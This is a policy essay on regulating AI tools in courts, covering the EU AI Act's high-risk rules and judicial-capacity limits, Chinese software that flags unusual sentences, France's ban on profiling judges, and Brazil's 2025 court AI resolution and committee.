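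Such a commission could have told the Wisconsin court how COMPAS used a defendant's sex to calculate risk, which neither side in *Loomis* could prove. It could also test a judge's summarising tool on closed case files.

The commission would need oversight too. Parliament would presumably fund it and could question its members, and anyone harmed by an unlawful decision could ask the High Court to review it. The commission would then check the courts' software while the courts checked the commission, much like Hurwicz's circle of guards. The weakness is that if the commission condemned a summarising tool and the supplier went to court, the judge hearing the case might use that tool every day.

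This would be less serious if the commission published its test files, with names removed, and its error counts. A university could then repeat the test and find any mistakes, as other researchers did with ProPublica's work on COMPAS. If the commission published only its conclusions, outsiders would have to take them on trust. The release could not include confidential code, but ProPublica did its analysis without the code.

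In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator. Whether it could oversee the courts would depend on the law that created it. British data protection law already bars its regulator from supervising judges acting in a judicial capacity (roughly, their work on cases), and a new AI law would probably contain a similar exception. The AI regulator might still be able to test the products that Microsoft and HMCTS supply. But if the exception covered any software that a judge uses to prepare a ruling, the regulator could not oversee Copilot, and the steering group would remain the only body able to withdraw it.

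## The EU AI Act: who may inspect a court's software

In the European Union, an outside authority will be able to inspect some of the software judges use, whereas in England and Wales only a committee of the judiciary oversees it. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, imposes legal duties on the suppliers of certain court tools and the courts that use them. Each state must name an independent authority to enforce those duties. But the Act forbids that authority to interfere with courts acting in a judicial capacity, so what it can inspect depends largely on how broadly that phrase is interpreted.

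Most of the duties will not apply to court tools until 2 December 2027. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first set of amendments to the Act, delayed them because technical standards were late and states had been slow to set up their authorities. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

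Public bodies and their suppliers have even longer, until 2 August 2030, to bring tools already on the market by December 2027 into line, unless the developer significantly changes the design before then. A court could install a new copy of an old product in 2029 and not have to comply until August 2030. The exception for design changes gives suppliers a reason to leave an old design alone, even when it needs improving.

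### Which court tools are high-risk

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, most of which Annex III lists by purpose. Point 8 covers AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes from the high-risk category purely administrative work that does not affect individual cases, such as anonymising judgments.

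Article 6(3) also exempts a listed tool if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. To qualify, the tool must do at least one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work a person has already finished;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
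- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make.

This exemption never applies to a tool that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely behaviour. Without this rule, the supplier of a reoffending score could claim that the score merely prepares for the judge's assessment, and the most consequential tools would be exempt from the duties.

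The table applies these rules to five tools. The classifications are likely readings, since no court has yet ruled on them.

| Tool | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription of hearings | Not high-risk | At most a preparatory task |
| Summary of a case file | Probably high-risk | Selects the facts the judge will see |
| Alert about an unusual sentence | Depends on timing | May influence a judge who has not yet decided |
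| Draft ruling | High-risk | Applies the law to the facts |
| Reoffending score | Always high-risk | Profiles a person |

Transcription shows a weakness of sorting tools by purpose. A bad transcript can change the evidence, even though the tool's purpose is only to turn speech into text. The supplier of a summarising tool will probably claim that its tool is also preparatory, but that claim is weaker because a judge who relies on the summary never learns what it left out.

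The sentence alert is the hardest tool to classify. If it appears after the judge has decided, and the judge can freely dismiss it, it fits the third description in the list. If it appears while the judge is still choosing a sentence, it is hard to argue that the alert has no influence. The tool also arguably profiles the judge, since EU law treats an evaluation of someone's performance at work as profiling. But that reading would nearly eliminate the exemption for tools that detect unusual decisions, so a court might well reject it.

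The supplier is the first to classify a tool. Before selling a listed tool as exempt, it must document its reasons and enter the tool in an EU database. The 2026 amendments removed the short summary of those reasons from the database entry, so a lawyer can see that a supplier called its summarising tool "preparatory" but not the reasons. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

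Whether a general chatbot is classified as high-risk depends on the use its supplier intends, so a company that sells one for everyday office work has not supplied a high-risk court tool. If a court then adopts the chatbot for legal research, the court may itself take on the developer's duties. The amendments require the company to help the court by providing documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. However, the company owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its product is not to be turned into a high-risk system, so a sentence in the terms of use could leave the court with the developer's duties but without the information the developer holds.

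### Is a statistical formula AI?

These rules apply only to tools that count as AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition, which requires a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions. A large language model clearly qualifies. Most risk scores use traditional statistics, and it is uncertain whether they qualify.

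The Dutch inspectorate concluded that OxRec, the probation score that ran on swapped formulas for seven years, was AI. Its developers had derived the weights statistically from the records of prisoners whose later offences they knew, and the inspectorate considered this supervised machine learning. The probation service disagreed, though both relied on the same European Commission guidelines.

Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, find the inspectorate's argument persuasive at first sight but not conclusive. They reject two simple arguments that OxRec falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system. The first is that OxRec does not keep learning while officers use it, but adapting is optional under the definition, which uses the word "may". The second is that the Commission's guidelines exclude very simple predictions, such as estimating tomorrow's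 temperature from last week's average, but OxRec weighs several facts together and could not be replaced by such a rule of thumb.

A stronger objection is that in OxRec's type of model, people choose the facts and how they fit together, and the computer finds only the weights. A neural network could find, without anyone suggesting it, that young defendants with many convictions form a separate risk group. This technical difference is real, but it is not the usual boundary between statistics and machine learning. Computer scientists call naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, machine learning, although it also finds only weights within a fixed structure.

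Bijlsma and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of algorithm do not differ in principle. They think a narrower reading of "infers" is still defensible, and that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, will eventually have to settle the question. Gijs van Dijck, who had warned about OxRec's neighbourhood score, concluded in 2022 that OxRec was covered, but he based this on an earlier draft of the definition.

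The inspectorate's decision on the three tools for sexual offences is harder to defend. It decided that they were not AI because people had devised their rules. Bijlsma and colleagues point out that those rules also rest on statistical research, and that the exception for human-made rules seems to be meant for things like database filters. The American PSA raises the same problem, since its weights are apparently rounded regression results. If rounding the weights by hand takes a score outside the Act, any developer can avoid the Act that way.

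A broad reading of the Act could extend it to statistical methods in general, including those used in schools, banks and hospitals, though only some of those uses would count as high-risk. A narrow reading could leave defendants unprotected in a field that Annex III names explicitly. The broad reading seems better for courts, because a wrong score does the same harm whatever statisticians call the method. Until the Court of Justice rules, authorities in different countries may treat the same formula differently.

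### What the duties make visible

The first duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a tool, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. This could be a company, a ministry or a court. The Dutch probation service, which ran OxRec's formulas in its own software, might well be a provider.

A provider must manage the tool's risks, test it before release and use data that suit the people and the place where it will operate. The provider must also write technical documentation covering the design, the data and the tests. National authorities can see this documentation, but judges and litigants have no general right to it. The Act already let small and medium-sized firms simplify the documentation, and the 2026 amendments extended this to somewhat larger firms.

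The court receives instructions for use, which must state the tool's accuracy and known limitations and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. A judge would find these more useful than the Wisconsin warnings about COMPAS, which mentioned possible errors without giving their size. But the provider certifies its own tool, and no outsider has to check the figures before it goes on sale. Among the systems in Annex III, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric ones, such as face recognition, as the European Parliament and Council explain.

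Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and ignore or override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laws rarely name this problem, but awareness is a modest aim. A provider could try to meet it with an on-screen warning. Article 14 does not require an experiment to find out whether judges then catch more errors, and the bail studies give little reason to assume that they would.

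Since February 2025 the Act has banned predictions of a person's offending based solely on profiling or personality traits. According to Bijlsma and colleagues, a reoffending score with no human assessment at the end could fall under this ban. Oversight by an officer who makes the final judgement therefore also helps to keep the tool lawful, whether or not the officer would notice a wrong score.

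Article 26 covers the deployer, the body that uses the tool under its authority, which will often be the court. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authority. It must also keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, but an appeal can easily take longer, so a court should keep them until the case is over.

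The Act also contains a general duty to train staff, which already applies and covers even low-risk tools. Employers originally had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the amendments, they need only take measures to support AI literacy, and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

For litigants, the most useful part of Article 26 is the duty to tell people when a high-risk tool helps to make a decision about them. English judges have no general duty of this kind, and American federal judges need only consider disclosure. People can also complain to the authority and ask the deployer to explain the tool's role in a decision, as Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* summarises. A court would most obviously give that explanation in its ruling. None of these rights helps a litigant whose judge used a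 tool the supplier classed as preparatory, at least until someone challenges the classification.

Article 27 requires a public body to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses a high-risk court tool. The assessment describes how the body will use the tool, how often and on whom, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the body will do if harm occurs. The authority receives the results but does not have to approve them. The amendments let the body reuse parts of its data protection assessment, which saves work if that assessment was done well.

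A summary goes into the EU database, and the public can read it if the tool falls under point 8. Scores that law enforcement bodies use fall under point 6, and their entries go into a section closed to the public. Bijlsma and colleagues place OxRec under point 6. If they are right, a Dutch defendant would learn less from the EU database than from the national algorithm register.

The amendments do make it easier to test whether a score treats ethnic groups differently. Such a test usually requires data on ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. Deployers of high-risk tools may now use this data to look for bias when no other data would be adequate. However, they are not obliged to look, and they may not give other parties access to the data. An outside university therefore could not repeat the test on the same records, although researchers were able to do so with ProPublica's data on COMPAS.

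### Where the inspector has to stop

Under Article 74(8), the national data protection authority or another equally independent body must supervise court tools, so a ministry of justice that answers to the government could not supervise them. In the Netherlands, a draft law names the data protection authority, whose chair has already cited OxRec as an example of AI.

On paper the authority has strong powers. It can demand the provider's documentation, training data and test data. It can also ask for the source code if it needs the code to judge whether the tool complies and other checks have proved insufficient. It can order corrections or take a dangerous tool off the market. Fines for most breaches run up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, though each state decides how far its authority may fine public bodies.

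Article 74(8) limits these powers. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, supervision must "in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities" or interfere with their activities when they act in a judicial capacity. Article 74(9) makes the European Data Protection Supervisor responsible for supervising AI in the EU's own institutions, except the Court of Justice when it acts in its judicial capacity.

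The phrase has a history in data protection law. Article 55(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bars data protection authorities from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity. The Court of Justice interpreted that rule in March 2022, in case C-245/20. The case arose from a hearing before the Dutch Council of State, which includes a high administrative court. A litigant's representative noticed that a journalist had papers from the case file showing the litigant's address and national identification number. The court routinely lent such papers to journalists for the day so they could follow hearings. When the litigant and the representative complained, the data protection authority replied that it had no power over the matter.

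The Court of Justice agreed with the authority. It held that "judicial capacity" covers what a judge does in deciding a particular case. It also covers other data processing in the course of a court's judicial activity, if outside supervision could directly or indirectly influence the judges' independence or weigh on their decisions. The court found that this included lending papers to journalists.

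If the Court reads the AI Act in the same way, a supervising authority surely may not inspect a judge's questions to a drafting tool. One could go further and argue that an authority able to withdraw a judge's research software has an indirect influence on the judge. If the limit extended that far, it would rule out most of the supervision that Article 74(8) sets up.

The wording of the AI Act offers some protection against this. The GDPR removes the authority's competence altogether, whereas Article 74(8) puts an authority in charge of court tools and then forbids it to interfere with judges. The legislators wrote a complete exclusion in Article 74(9) but not in Article 74(8), so they must have expected national authorities to inspect something in the area of justice.

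The supplier is the safest party to inspect, because an authority that reads a company's test results, or runs its software on the company's own test files, learns nothing about any judge. The same should apply when a ministry built the software. A court's general arrangements, such as its training and its fundamental rights assessment, are probably open to inspection too, since they concern no particular case. Inspecting logs is more doubtful, because they may show when a judge consulted a tool and about which case. A judge's questions and unpublished drafts should stay closed to inspection.

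An inspector who stays within this limit can test the tool but can learn little about how judges use it. In the earlier invented example, a tool made 30 errors in 1,000 summaries and the judge missed 12 of them. The authority could estimate the tool's error rate by testing the software, but it could not find out how many errors the judge missed without studying the judge's work, unless judges volunteered for a test on closed files. An outside authority is therefore least able to verify human oversight, the duty that depends most on judges.

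Other bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain documents about a tool if they need them for their work. Under the amendments, these requests go through the supervising authority. If that authority cannot get a record from a court, these bodies cannot get it this way either, although they keep any powers they have under other laws.

The amendments also limit the European Commission's role in supervising court software. Its AI Office has become the sole supervisor of many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same supplier. But the European Parliament and Council made an exception for tools used in the administration of justice, which national authorities still supervise. The Commission still supervises the general-purpose models themselves. A drafting assistant for judges may therefore have one supervisor for its language model and another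 for the finished tool, though a fault could lie in either the model or the tool.

### Supervisors inside the judiciary

Data protection law suggests a way to check what outsiders are not allowed to see. Under the GDPR's preamble, states may have special bodies within the judicial system supervise judicial data processing, and several states have done so.

In Ireland, the Chief Justice assigns a judge to the task. In Spain, the General Council of the Judiciary, which also appoints and disciplines judges, is responsible. In Bulgaria, it is the inspectorate attached to the Supreme Judicial Council. In the Netherlands, the Procurator General at the Supreme Court, an independent official who also deals with complaints about judges' conduct, supervises the ordinary courts. The highest Dutch administrative courts have a joint committee that advises on complaints.

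These bodies exist to protect personal data, and the AI Act does not automatically extend their role to software. In Spain, a government bill of March 2025 would do so by making the General Council of the Judiciary responsible for AI in the justice system. An inspection by the council of how judges use a tool would presumably threaten their independence less than one by a ministry or an ordinary regulator. The council would still need engineers and statisticians, because handling complaints about leaked personal data does little to prepare it for testing a language model.

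The Spanish council also shows that a body inside the judicial system can have political problems. Parliament chooses the council's members, and because the main parties could not agree on replacements, the old members stayed more than five years after their terms ended in 2018. An Irish judge who supervises other judges avoids that problem but has to inspect colleagues.

The AI Act does not require states to set up such a body. In a state without one, the authority may find a summarising tool accurate enough to sell, but no supervisor will check whether the judges who use it still read the file.

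## China: software that checks the judges

The EU's AI Act keeps outside inspectors away from a judge's work on a case. In China, court leaders supervise that work as it happens, increasingly with software that flags unusual draft rulings to the judge or the judge's superiors. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo 2026), which is based on fieldwork in China, quotes a provincial high court describing the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

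### How a deviation warning works

The software first finds comparable cases. It can turn the text of each ruling into a list of numbers, so that rulings about similar events get similar numbers, or it can pick out particular facts, such as the value of the stolen goods. It then collects the sentences imposed in the closest matches, calculates a normal range and checks whether the sentence in the judge's draft falls within it. A 2017 report on the computerisation of Chinese courts, using Zhejiang province as its example, justifies such warnings on the grounds that one judge can know only a limited number of cases.

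Courts differ in who receives the warning. In Yibin, Sichuan, each court chose in advance which kinds of case its platform would flag. The warning went to a higher court, where a person decided what to do, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China’s Smart Court Systems*. Luo describes systems in which judges must justify a deviation to their court's leadership before proceeding, and some that automatically propose a "correction".

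Suppose a judge plans to sentence a thief to 8 months in prison. The software finds 200 thefts of about the same value, with an average sentence of 20 months and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 4 months. If the normal range is two standard deviations either side of the average, it runs from 12 to 28 months, so the software flags the 8-month sentence.

But the judge chose this sentence because the thief had repaid the victim. If 40 of the 200 thieves had also done so, and their sentences averaged 13 months with a standard deviation of 3, the normal range for that group would be 7 to 19 months and the software would give no warning. Both calculations are correct, and the result depends on whether somebody set the software to consider repayment when it looks for similar cases.

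Somebody must also choose the width of the range. If sentences follow a bell curve, a range of two standard deviations on either side of the mean flags about 5% of rulings, even if all of them are proper. A range of one standard deviation flags about 32%. In a court with 1,000 such rulings a year, the wider range would produce about 50 warnings and the narrower one about 320.

### What is in use in 2026

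Since 2020 the Supreme People's Court has required judges to search for similar cases before deciding certain kinds of dispute. An official report for 2023 claimed that over 97% of Chinese courts had software that suggests similar cases, 91% had sentencing tools and 98% used generative AI (Sprick, 2026, *AI for China's Courts*). The last figure is surprisingly high for 2023 and may include older programs that fill in templates. None of the figures measure how often judges follow the tools.

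Shanghai's "206" system handles criminal cases. The technology company iFlytek developed it with the courts, prosecutors and police, and a Shanghai court formally adopted it in 2019, according to Sixth Tone's *Shanghai Court Adopts New AI Assistant*. It transcribes hearings, recommends similar cases and offers a reference point for sentencing. It also looks for logical gaps in the chain of evidence, and had helped with over 31,000 cases by April 2019, according to officials quoted in China Daily's *Shanghai improves legal practice with intelligent system* (2019).

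The city's newer "digital court" is more clearly a system for supervising judges. According to a tender document from the Shanghai courts, the project began in 2023 with programs that flag defects in cases, and the courts now want to extend it to helping judges. The tender for the supervision software describes monitoring each case from filing until after judgment, with warnings about poor quality, irregular procedure and possible corruption.

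Many of these warnings are probably harmless. One planned check is whether an order to freeze assets before a lawsuit cites the right legal provisions. This check barely limits the judge's discretion, unlike a warning that a sentence is too short.

Shenzhen's system, in use since June 2024, mainly assists judges. It uses a large language model that the city's Intermediate People's Court developed with an AI company. The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) describes its main functions in *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), through an interview with Liu Zhuang, a law professor in Hong Kong. The system summarises the facts and the points in dispute, suggests questions for the hearing, and drafts the reasons for a judgment. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, found that judges decide first, then have the model write reasons for the decision, and finally revise those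 reasons.

By September 2026 the Shenzhen system had assisted in more than 600,000 cases. The Supreme People's Court had built the system's functions into the national case platform, and 23 courts in 11 provinces were testing them before a wider roll-out. These are official claims. *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), published by 百姓关注, an account run by a Guizhou television channel, repeats them along with the judgement that the results were very good.

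The Shenzhen court also says that its judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024, according to Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. The system may well have contributed to the increase, but the comparison does not separate its effect from other changes or measure quality. At 744 cases a year, a judge finishes about three every working day, which leaves little time to check generated reasons against the file unless most of the cases are simple.

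The Supreme People's Court launched its own AI model, Faxin, in November 2024. Tsinghua University and Modelbest, a company with roots at the university, developed it using sources that include a database of nearly 160 million court decisions. According to Practice Source's *China unveils AI model to facilitate judicial work*, an official at the launch promised help with legal documents and stronger supervision to prevent mistakes. The same model may therefore both draft documents for judges and check the judges' work.

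Sprick could not establish how the court had tested Faxin. Other Chinese models did well at predicting criminal sentences on LawBench, a set of legal tests, but much worse when they had to cite or apply the right article of a law. Such a model is better suited to flagging unusual sentences than to drafting reasons. Liu thinks errors about the law are no longer a serious problem in Shenzhen, because the system there looks up the law in a database before it writes. He relies partly on what judges told him, so a measured error rate would be more convincing.

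### The judge decides, but must explain

The Supreme People's Court issued the main national policy, *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2022. Under article 5, AI may never decide a case in place of a judge, however good the technology becomes. Its output is for reference only, and the judge remains responsible. Users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

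Chinese officials have kept to this position in public. The court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). The Shenzhen court has helped write rules for AI agents, which can plan and carry out several steps by themselves. Under these rules, which SRIBD's *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field* summarises, courts may not delegate judicial decisions to an agent, and nobody may switch off the record of what it did.

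Article 10 of the same 2022 opinion, however, encourages courts to develop warnings about rulings that deviate from the usual standards. The right to decline assistance lets a judge close a drafting tool, but it does little against these warnings, because the user of a warning system is arguably the court president, who has no reason to turn it off.

The judge in the theft example can keep the sentence at 8 months and write an explanation for the court's leaders, or change it to 12 months and clear the warning. An hour spent on the explanation would take up a large part of the time available for a case at Shenzhen's pace. Chinese judges are also responsible for life for the quality of their rulings, as Yicai points out. If the thief reoffends after the shorter sentence, the file will show that the judge ignored a warning, whereas a judge who gave 12 months can point to 200 earlier cases.

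The judge still decides, as article 5 requires, but it is now harder to be lenient than to conform. In the American bail studies, judges often overrode risk scores, but that is not very reassuring about China because those judges did not have to persuade a superior first.

Asking a judge to explain an unusual sentence is reasonable in itself. If the explanation is in a published ruling, the parties and an appeal court can check it. The procedure Luo describes is worse because the judge explains the sentence to the court's leaders before the ruling is final. The thief's lawyer presumably never sees that explanation, so cannot point out that the software ignored the repayment.

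Luo does not say how many courts require such explanations. Jiangsu judges described one drafting platform to him as "multiple-choice justice", but other courts may allow their judges more discretion.

### The case for the warnings

Chinese courts had good reasons to want more consistency. According to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, two senior judges of the Supreme People's Court, writing with others in 2011, argued that similar cases had different results because judges differed in ability and local authorities interfered. An inexperienced judge who has seen five cases of a particular kind of fraud can learn a lot from 500 others.

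Judges in other countries are inconsistent too. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Buckland, a former British justice minister, cites an American study in which one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. He thinks software could make such decisions more consistent, but he also worries about bias in its data.

Warnings can also make corruption harder. If a local official persuades a judge to give a friend a lighter sentence and the platform alerts a higher court, the official has to persuade that court too. But a corrupt judge who knows the range can stay inside it. In the theft example, a bribed judge could cut the usual 20 months to 12 without triggering a warning. The platform would also flag an honest judge who chose 8 months for a good reason.

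The best figures on AI-assisted sentencing come from Shanghai's prosecutors, who recommend sentences to the judge. *Access to technology, access to justice* (Wu and Lin, 2025) studies the 206 system. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (European Chinese Law Research Hub, 2026) presents research that uses exclusive data from the city's prosecution service. Cases with AI assistance took 23% less time, and judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences that prosecutors recommended with AI support, compared with 65.6% of those recommended without it.

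The time saving may be real, though prosecutors may also have used AI more often in routine cases. The higher acceptance rate could mean that the recommendations were better, or only that they were closer to what judges usually do. The researchers also found an anchoring effect. Once prosecutors had seen the software's number, they found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts might have justified a different one.

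If a court's own software learned from the same past rulings, it is hardly an independent check on the prosecutors' recommendations.

### The case against

A deviation warning measures only whether a ruling is unusual, so it can flag a correct one. If courts in a province have punished migrant workers too harshly for years, the software will treat the harsh sentences as normal and flag the first judge who sentences these workers fairly. The warnings would then make the error harder to correct. Buckland makes a similar point about an asylum tool that learns from biased decisions and feeds its own output back into the data.

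Repeated use can also narrow the range. For the same 200 thefts, a range of one standard deviation either side of the average is 16 to 24 months. Suppose judges move every flagged sentence to the nearest edge of that range, and the software later recalculates the range from the new sentences alone. If the original sentences followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would fall from 4 months to about 2.9, and the new range would be roughly 17 to 23 months. Sentencing would look more consistent in the court's statistics, although nobody had decided that 16 months was too lenient.

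In practice the range would shrink more slowly, because old rulings stay in the database and some judges insist on their view. A court could prevent much of the shrinking by recording which sentences judges changed after a warning and leaving those out of the database.

Liu has a related worry about Shenzhen, even though judges there decide before the model writes. Judges sometimes discover that a decision is unsound by writing out the reasons for it. A model that always produces a well-organised argument for the judge's first view could remove that opportunity. He and his colleagues call this the "echo of bias". Liu told Yicai that there is not yet enough evidence for it, and he still considers the system low-risk, with large benefits.

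*The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* argues that a shift from human intuition to advanced AI could threaten judicial independence and help authoritarian governments. The argument is mainly about future systems that could replace most of a judge's work. The Chinese warnings suggest that much simpler technology may be enough, since a calculation using only an average and a standard deviation can put pressure on a judge if a superior receives the result.

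Before these systems, a court president who wanted harsher sentences for theft had to tell the judges, who might object or remember the conversation. Now the president could get much the same result by changing which cases the software counts as similar. Luo reports that internal court authorities often decide which cases count. The judges would see more warnings but might never learn why.

### Who checks the software?

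The Supreme People's Court has the most influence over what the software treats as a good example. Besides the huge database of ordinary judgments, it maintains a smaller Case Database of cases it has reviewed and approved. The blog Supreme People's Court Monitor says this contains 4,338 edited cases. By choosing the cases, the court can keep bad rulings out of the comparison, along with rulings it merely dislikes.

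Companies write much of the code. In Shenzhen, the court assigned 11 judges to work full-time with the developer, which is a sensible way to find faults an engineer would miss. But those judges helped make the product, so they cannot audit it independently. A law professor quoted in Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* warned that technology companies and investors could erode judicial power. So far the courts seem to have kept a good deal of control over the companies, at least in Shenzhen.

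The Communist Party influences the software mainly through general rules and political goals. The 2022 opinion requires developers to build "Core Socialist Values" into judicial AI from beginning to end. Faxin's marketers promise a correct political orientation. Sprick describes Chinese safety tests that cover political topics as well as discrimination and illegal content. Such tests might stop a model from criticising the government, but they would not reveal whether it had omitted a witness's retraction.

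Article 6 of the opinion requires courts to open their systems to examination by "relevant authoritative entities", but does not identify them. Article 20 mentions ethics councils and security assessments. China has no dedicated law on AI in criminal proceedings, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. In effect, the courts that set the ranges also decide who may inspect them. England's senior judges also oversee their own tools, but they have not used those tools to monitor their junior colleagues.

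Outsiders could still test the warnings if they had the rulings, much as ProPublica tested COMPAS without its formula, but the rulings have become harder to get. Chinese courts put 19.2 million judgments online in 2020 but only about 5 million in 2023. The figure rose to about 11 million in 2025, according to Yicai. A separate national database opened in January 2024, but only court staff can use it. A lawyer who suspects that a warning pushed up a client's sentence may be unable to find the cases behind it. Liu wants the courts to publish all their judgments, which would help outsiders more than another statement that the judge remains responsible.

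### The French ban

France made nearly the opposite choice in 2019. Article 33 of its justice reform law forbids reusing the identities of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban because profiles of individual judges could lead to pressure on them or help litigants choose a favourable court.

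Under the ban, companies can still calculate the usual sentence for a particular kind of theft, as long as they do not use judges' identities. A French judge can therefore learn from past cases without getting a personal score. The ban protects judges from the kind of pressure Luo describes, but also from legitimate scrutiny. Researchers checking whether one French judge grants asylum to 5% of applicants and another to 88% would risk prosecution if they used the judges' names. A ban on using such profiles to discipline or pressure judges, with an exception for research that conceals their names, would have done less damage.

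## Brazil and India: written rules for a whole court system

Brazilian courts are allowed to use software that flags rulings out of line with the usual pattern, as Chinese courts do. Brazil's national rules class this software as low-risk, but they also created a national committee that can order audits of court software and ban some commercial products. India's High Courts have also written rules on AI, which mostly set out what judges may and may not do.

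### From an inquiry to a resolution

The National Council of Justice (CNJ) supervises and disciplines nearly all of Brazil's judges. In November 2023 it opened an inquiry into a federal judge who had signed a ruling that cited invented precedents, apparently from ChatGPT. The losing side's lawyer had noticed that the precedents didn't exist. The judge called it a mistake and pointed to his office's heavy workload.

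Such an inquiry can establish whether a judge behaved properly, but it does little about the software, which other judges can keep using. The council's AI rules, Resolution 332, dated from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The council replaced them with *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (CNJ, 2025), which took effect 120 days after publication and gave courts a year to make their existing tools comply.

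The new resolution bans some tools and sorts the rest into two classes.

| Class | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Predicting reoffending from a person's traits or behaviour to justify a ruling; ranking people to judge their credibility; reading emotions from biometric data; tools whose output nobody can revise | Courts may not develop or use them |
| High-risk | Weighing evidence; deciding whether facts amount to a crime; reaching conclusions on how the law applies to a case | Registration before development, an impact assessment, regular audits |
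| Low-risk | Summaries, transcripts and anonymisation; alerts about unusual rulings; draft text that follows the judge's instructions | Registration before use, periodic review |

A Brazilian judge probably could not use a COMPAS or OxRec score to justify a ruling. The ban means courts don't have to validate such scores, but judges still have to estimate how dangerous someone is when deciding whether to detain them before trial.

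Brazil classes summaries as low-risk, whereas the EU's AI Act probably classes them as high-risk. Brazil's choice is hard to defend, given what a summary can leave out. Barboza and Buss (2026) argue in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* ("Who decides what the judge sees?") that the resolution still leaves decisive stages of judging outside its control.

Drafting tools can be low-risk or high-risk, depending on what the judge asks for. Telling the software to draft a rejection of a claim for two stated reasons is low-risk, but asking it who should win is high-risk because the answer is a conclusion about the law. Judges may not use outside chatbots for high-risk purposes, but a court would need a record of the judge's question to know that a judge had done so.

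The court that builds or buys a tool also rates its risk. The council surveyed the courts in late 2025, and its *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) lists 157 AI projects in 43 courts. Of these projects, 56 generated text such as draft rulings, yet the courts had rated only 6 of the 157 high-risk. They had rated 108 low-risk and one "medium", a class that the resolution does not contain, and had not assessed another 40.

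### Who sits on the committee and what it can stop

The National Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the Judiciary has 14 full members and 13 alternates. The president of the council, who also heads the Supreme Federal Court, appoints them. The voting members include members and staff of the council, judges from several branches of the courts, and representatives of the judges' schools. Representatives of the bar, the prosecutors, the public defenders and civil society also have seats, but they can speak and not vote.

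The committee can:

- change a tool's risk class and order an impact assessment;
- order audits, decide how often courts must carry them out, and set a deadline for correcting faults;
- forbid a commercial generative AI product, or restrict it to low-risk work;
- refuse permission for high-risk facial recognition.

The resolution is less clear about who can switch off a court's own software. It requires that a tool be suspended, corrected or removed if it turns out to be biased, but does not specify who must do this. Presumably the court that runs the tool must act. If the court misses the committee's deadline, the committee can report it to "the competent body". The committee has no disciplinary role, and the full council can overturn its decisions.

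Its voting rules, in the CNJ's *Portaria Presidência nº 166 de 23 de abril de 2026* (2026), make it harder to tighten control of a tool than to relax it. Raising a tool's risk class takes an absolute majority of all voting members, but lowering it takes only a majority of those present. If six of ten voting members attend, four can lower a tool's class, but raising it takes all six. The drafters probably wanted to protect the courts' autonomy, but a wrongly low rating does more harm than a wrongly high one because it removes the duty to assess the tool's impact.

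If there are signs that a tool violates fundamental rights, the bar and the prosecutors can see its impact assessment and petition the committee to consider an audit. The committee's president cannot dismiss a petition from them or the public defenders without putting it to the committee. This gives outsiders a useful form of alarm oversight, which relies on lawyers who can look at a tool across many cases rather than on a single litigant who has lost a case.

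### A register with gaps

Courts must enter every AI tool, including those still in development, in a national register called Sinapses. The council must publish a plain-language list of the tools and their risk ratings. Unlike the Dutch algorithm register, Sinapses was also built to store, test and audit the models themselves, though courts do not have to deposit source code protected by a licence.

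In the survey, the courts had registered 51 of the 157 projects and expected to register 42 more soon. They did not intend to register 21 others, although the resolution requires registration. In its minutes of 5 December, the CNJ's *Ata n. 2429823* (2025), the committee gave a total of 55 and complained of low engagement.

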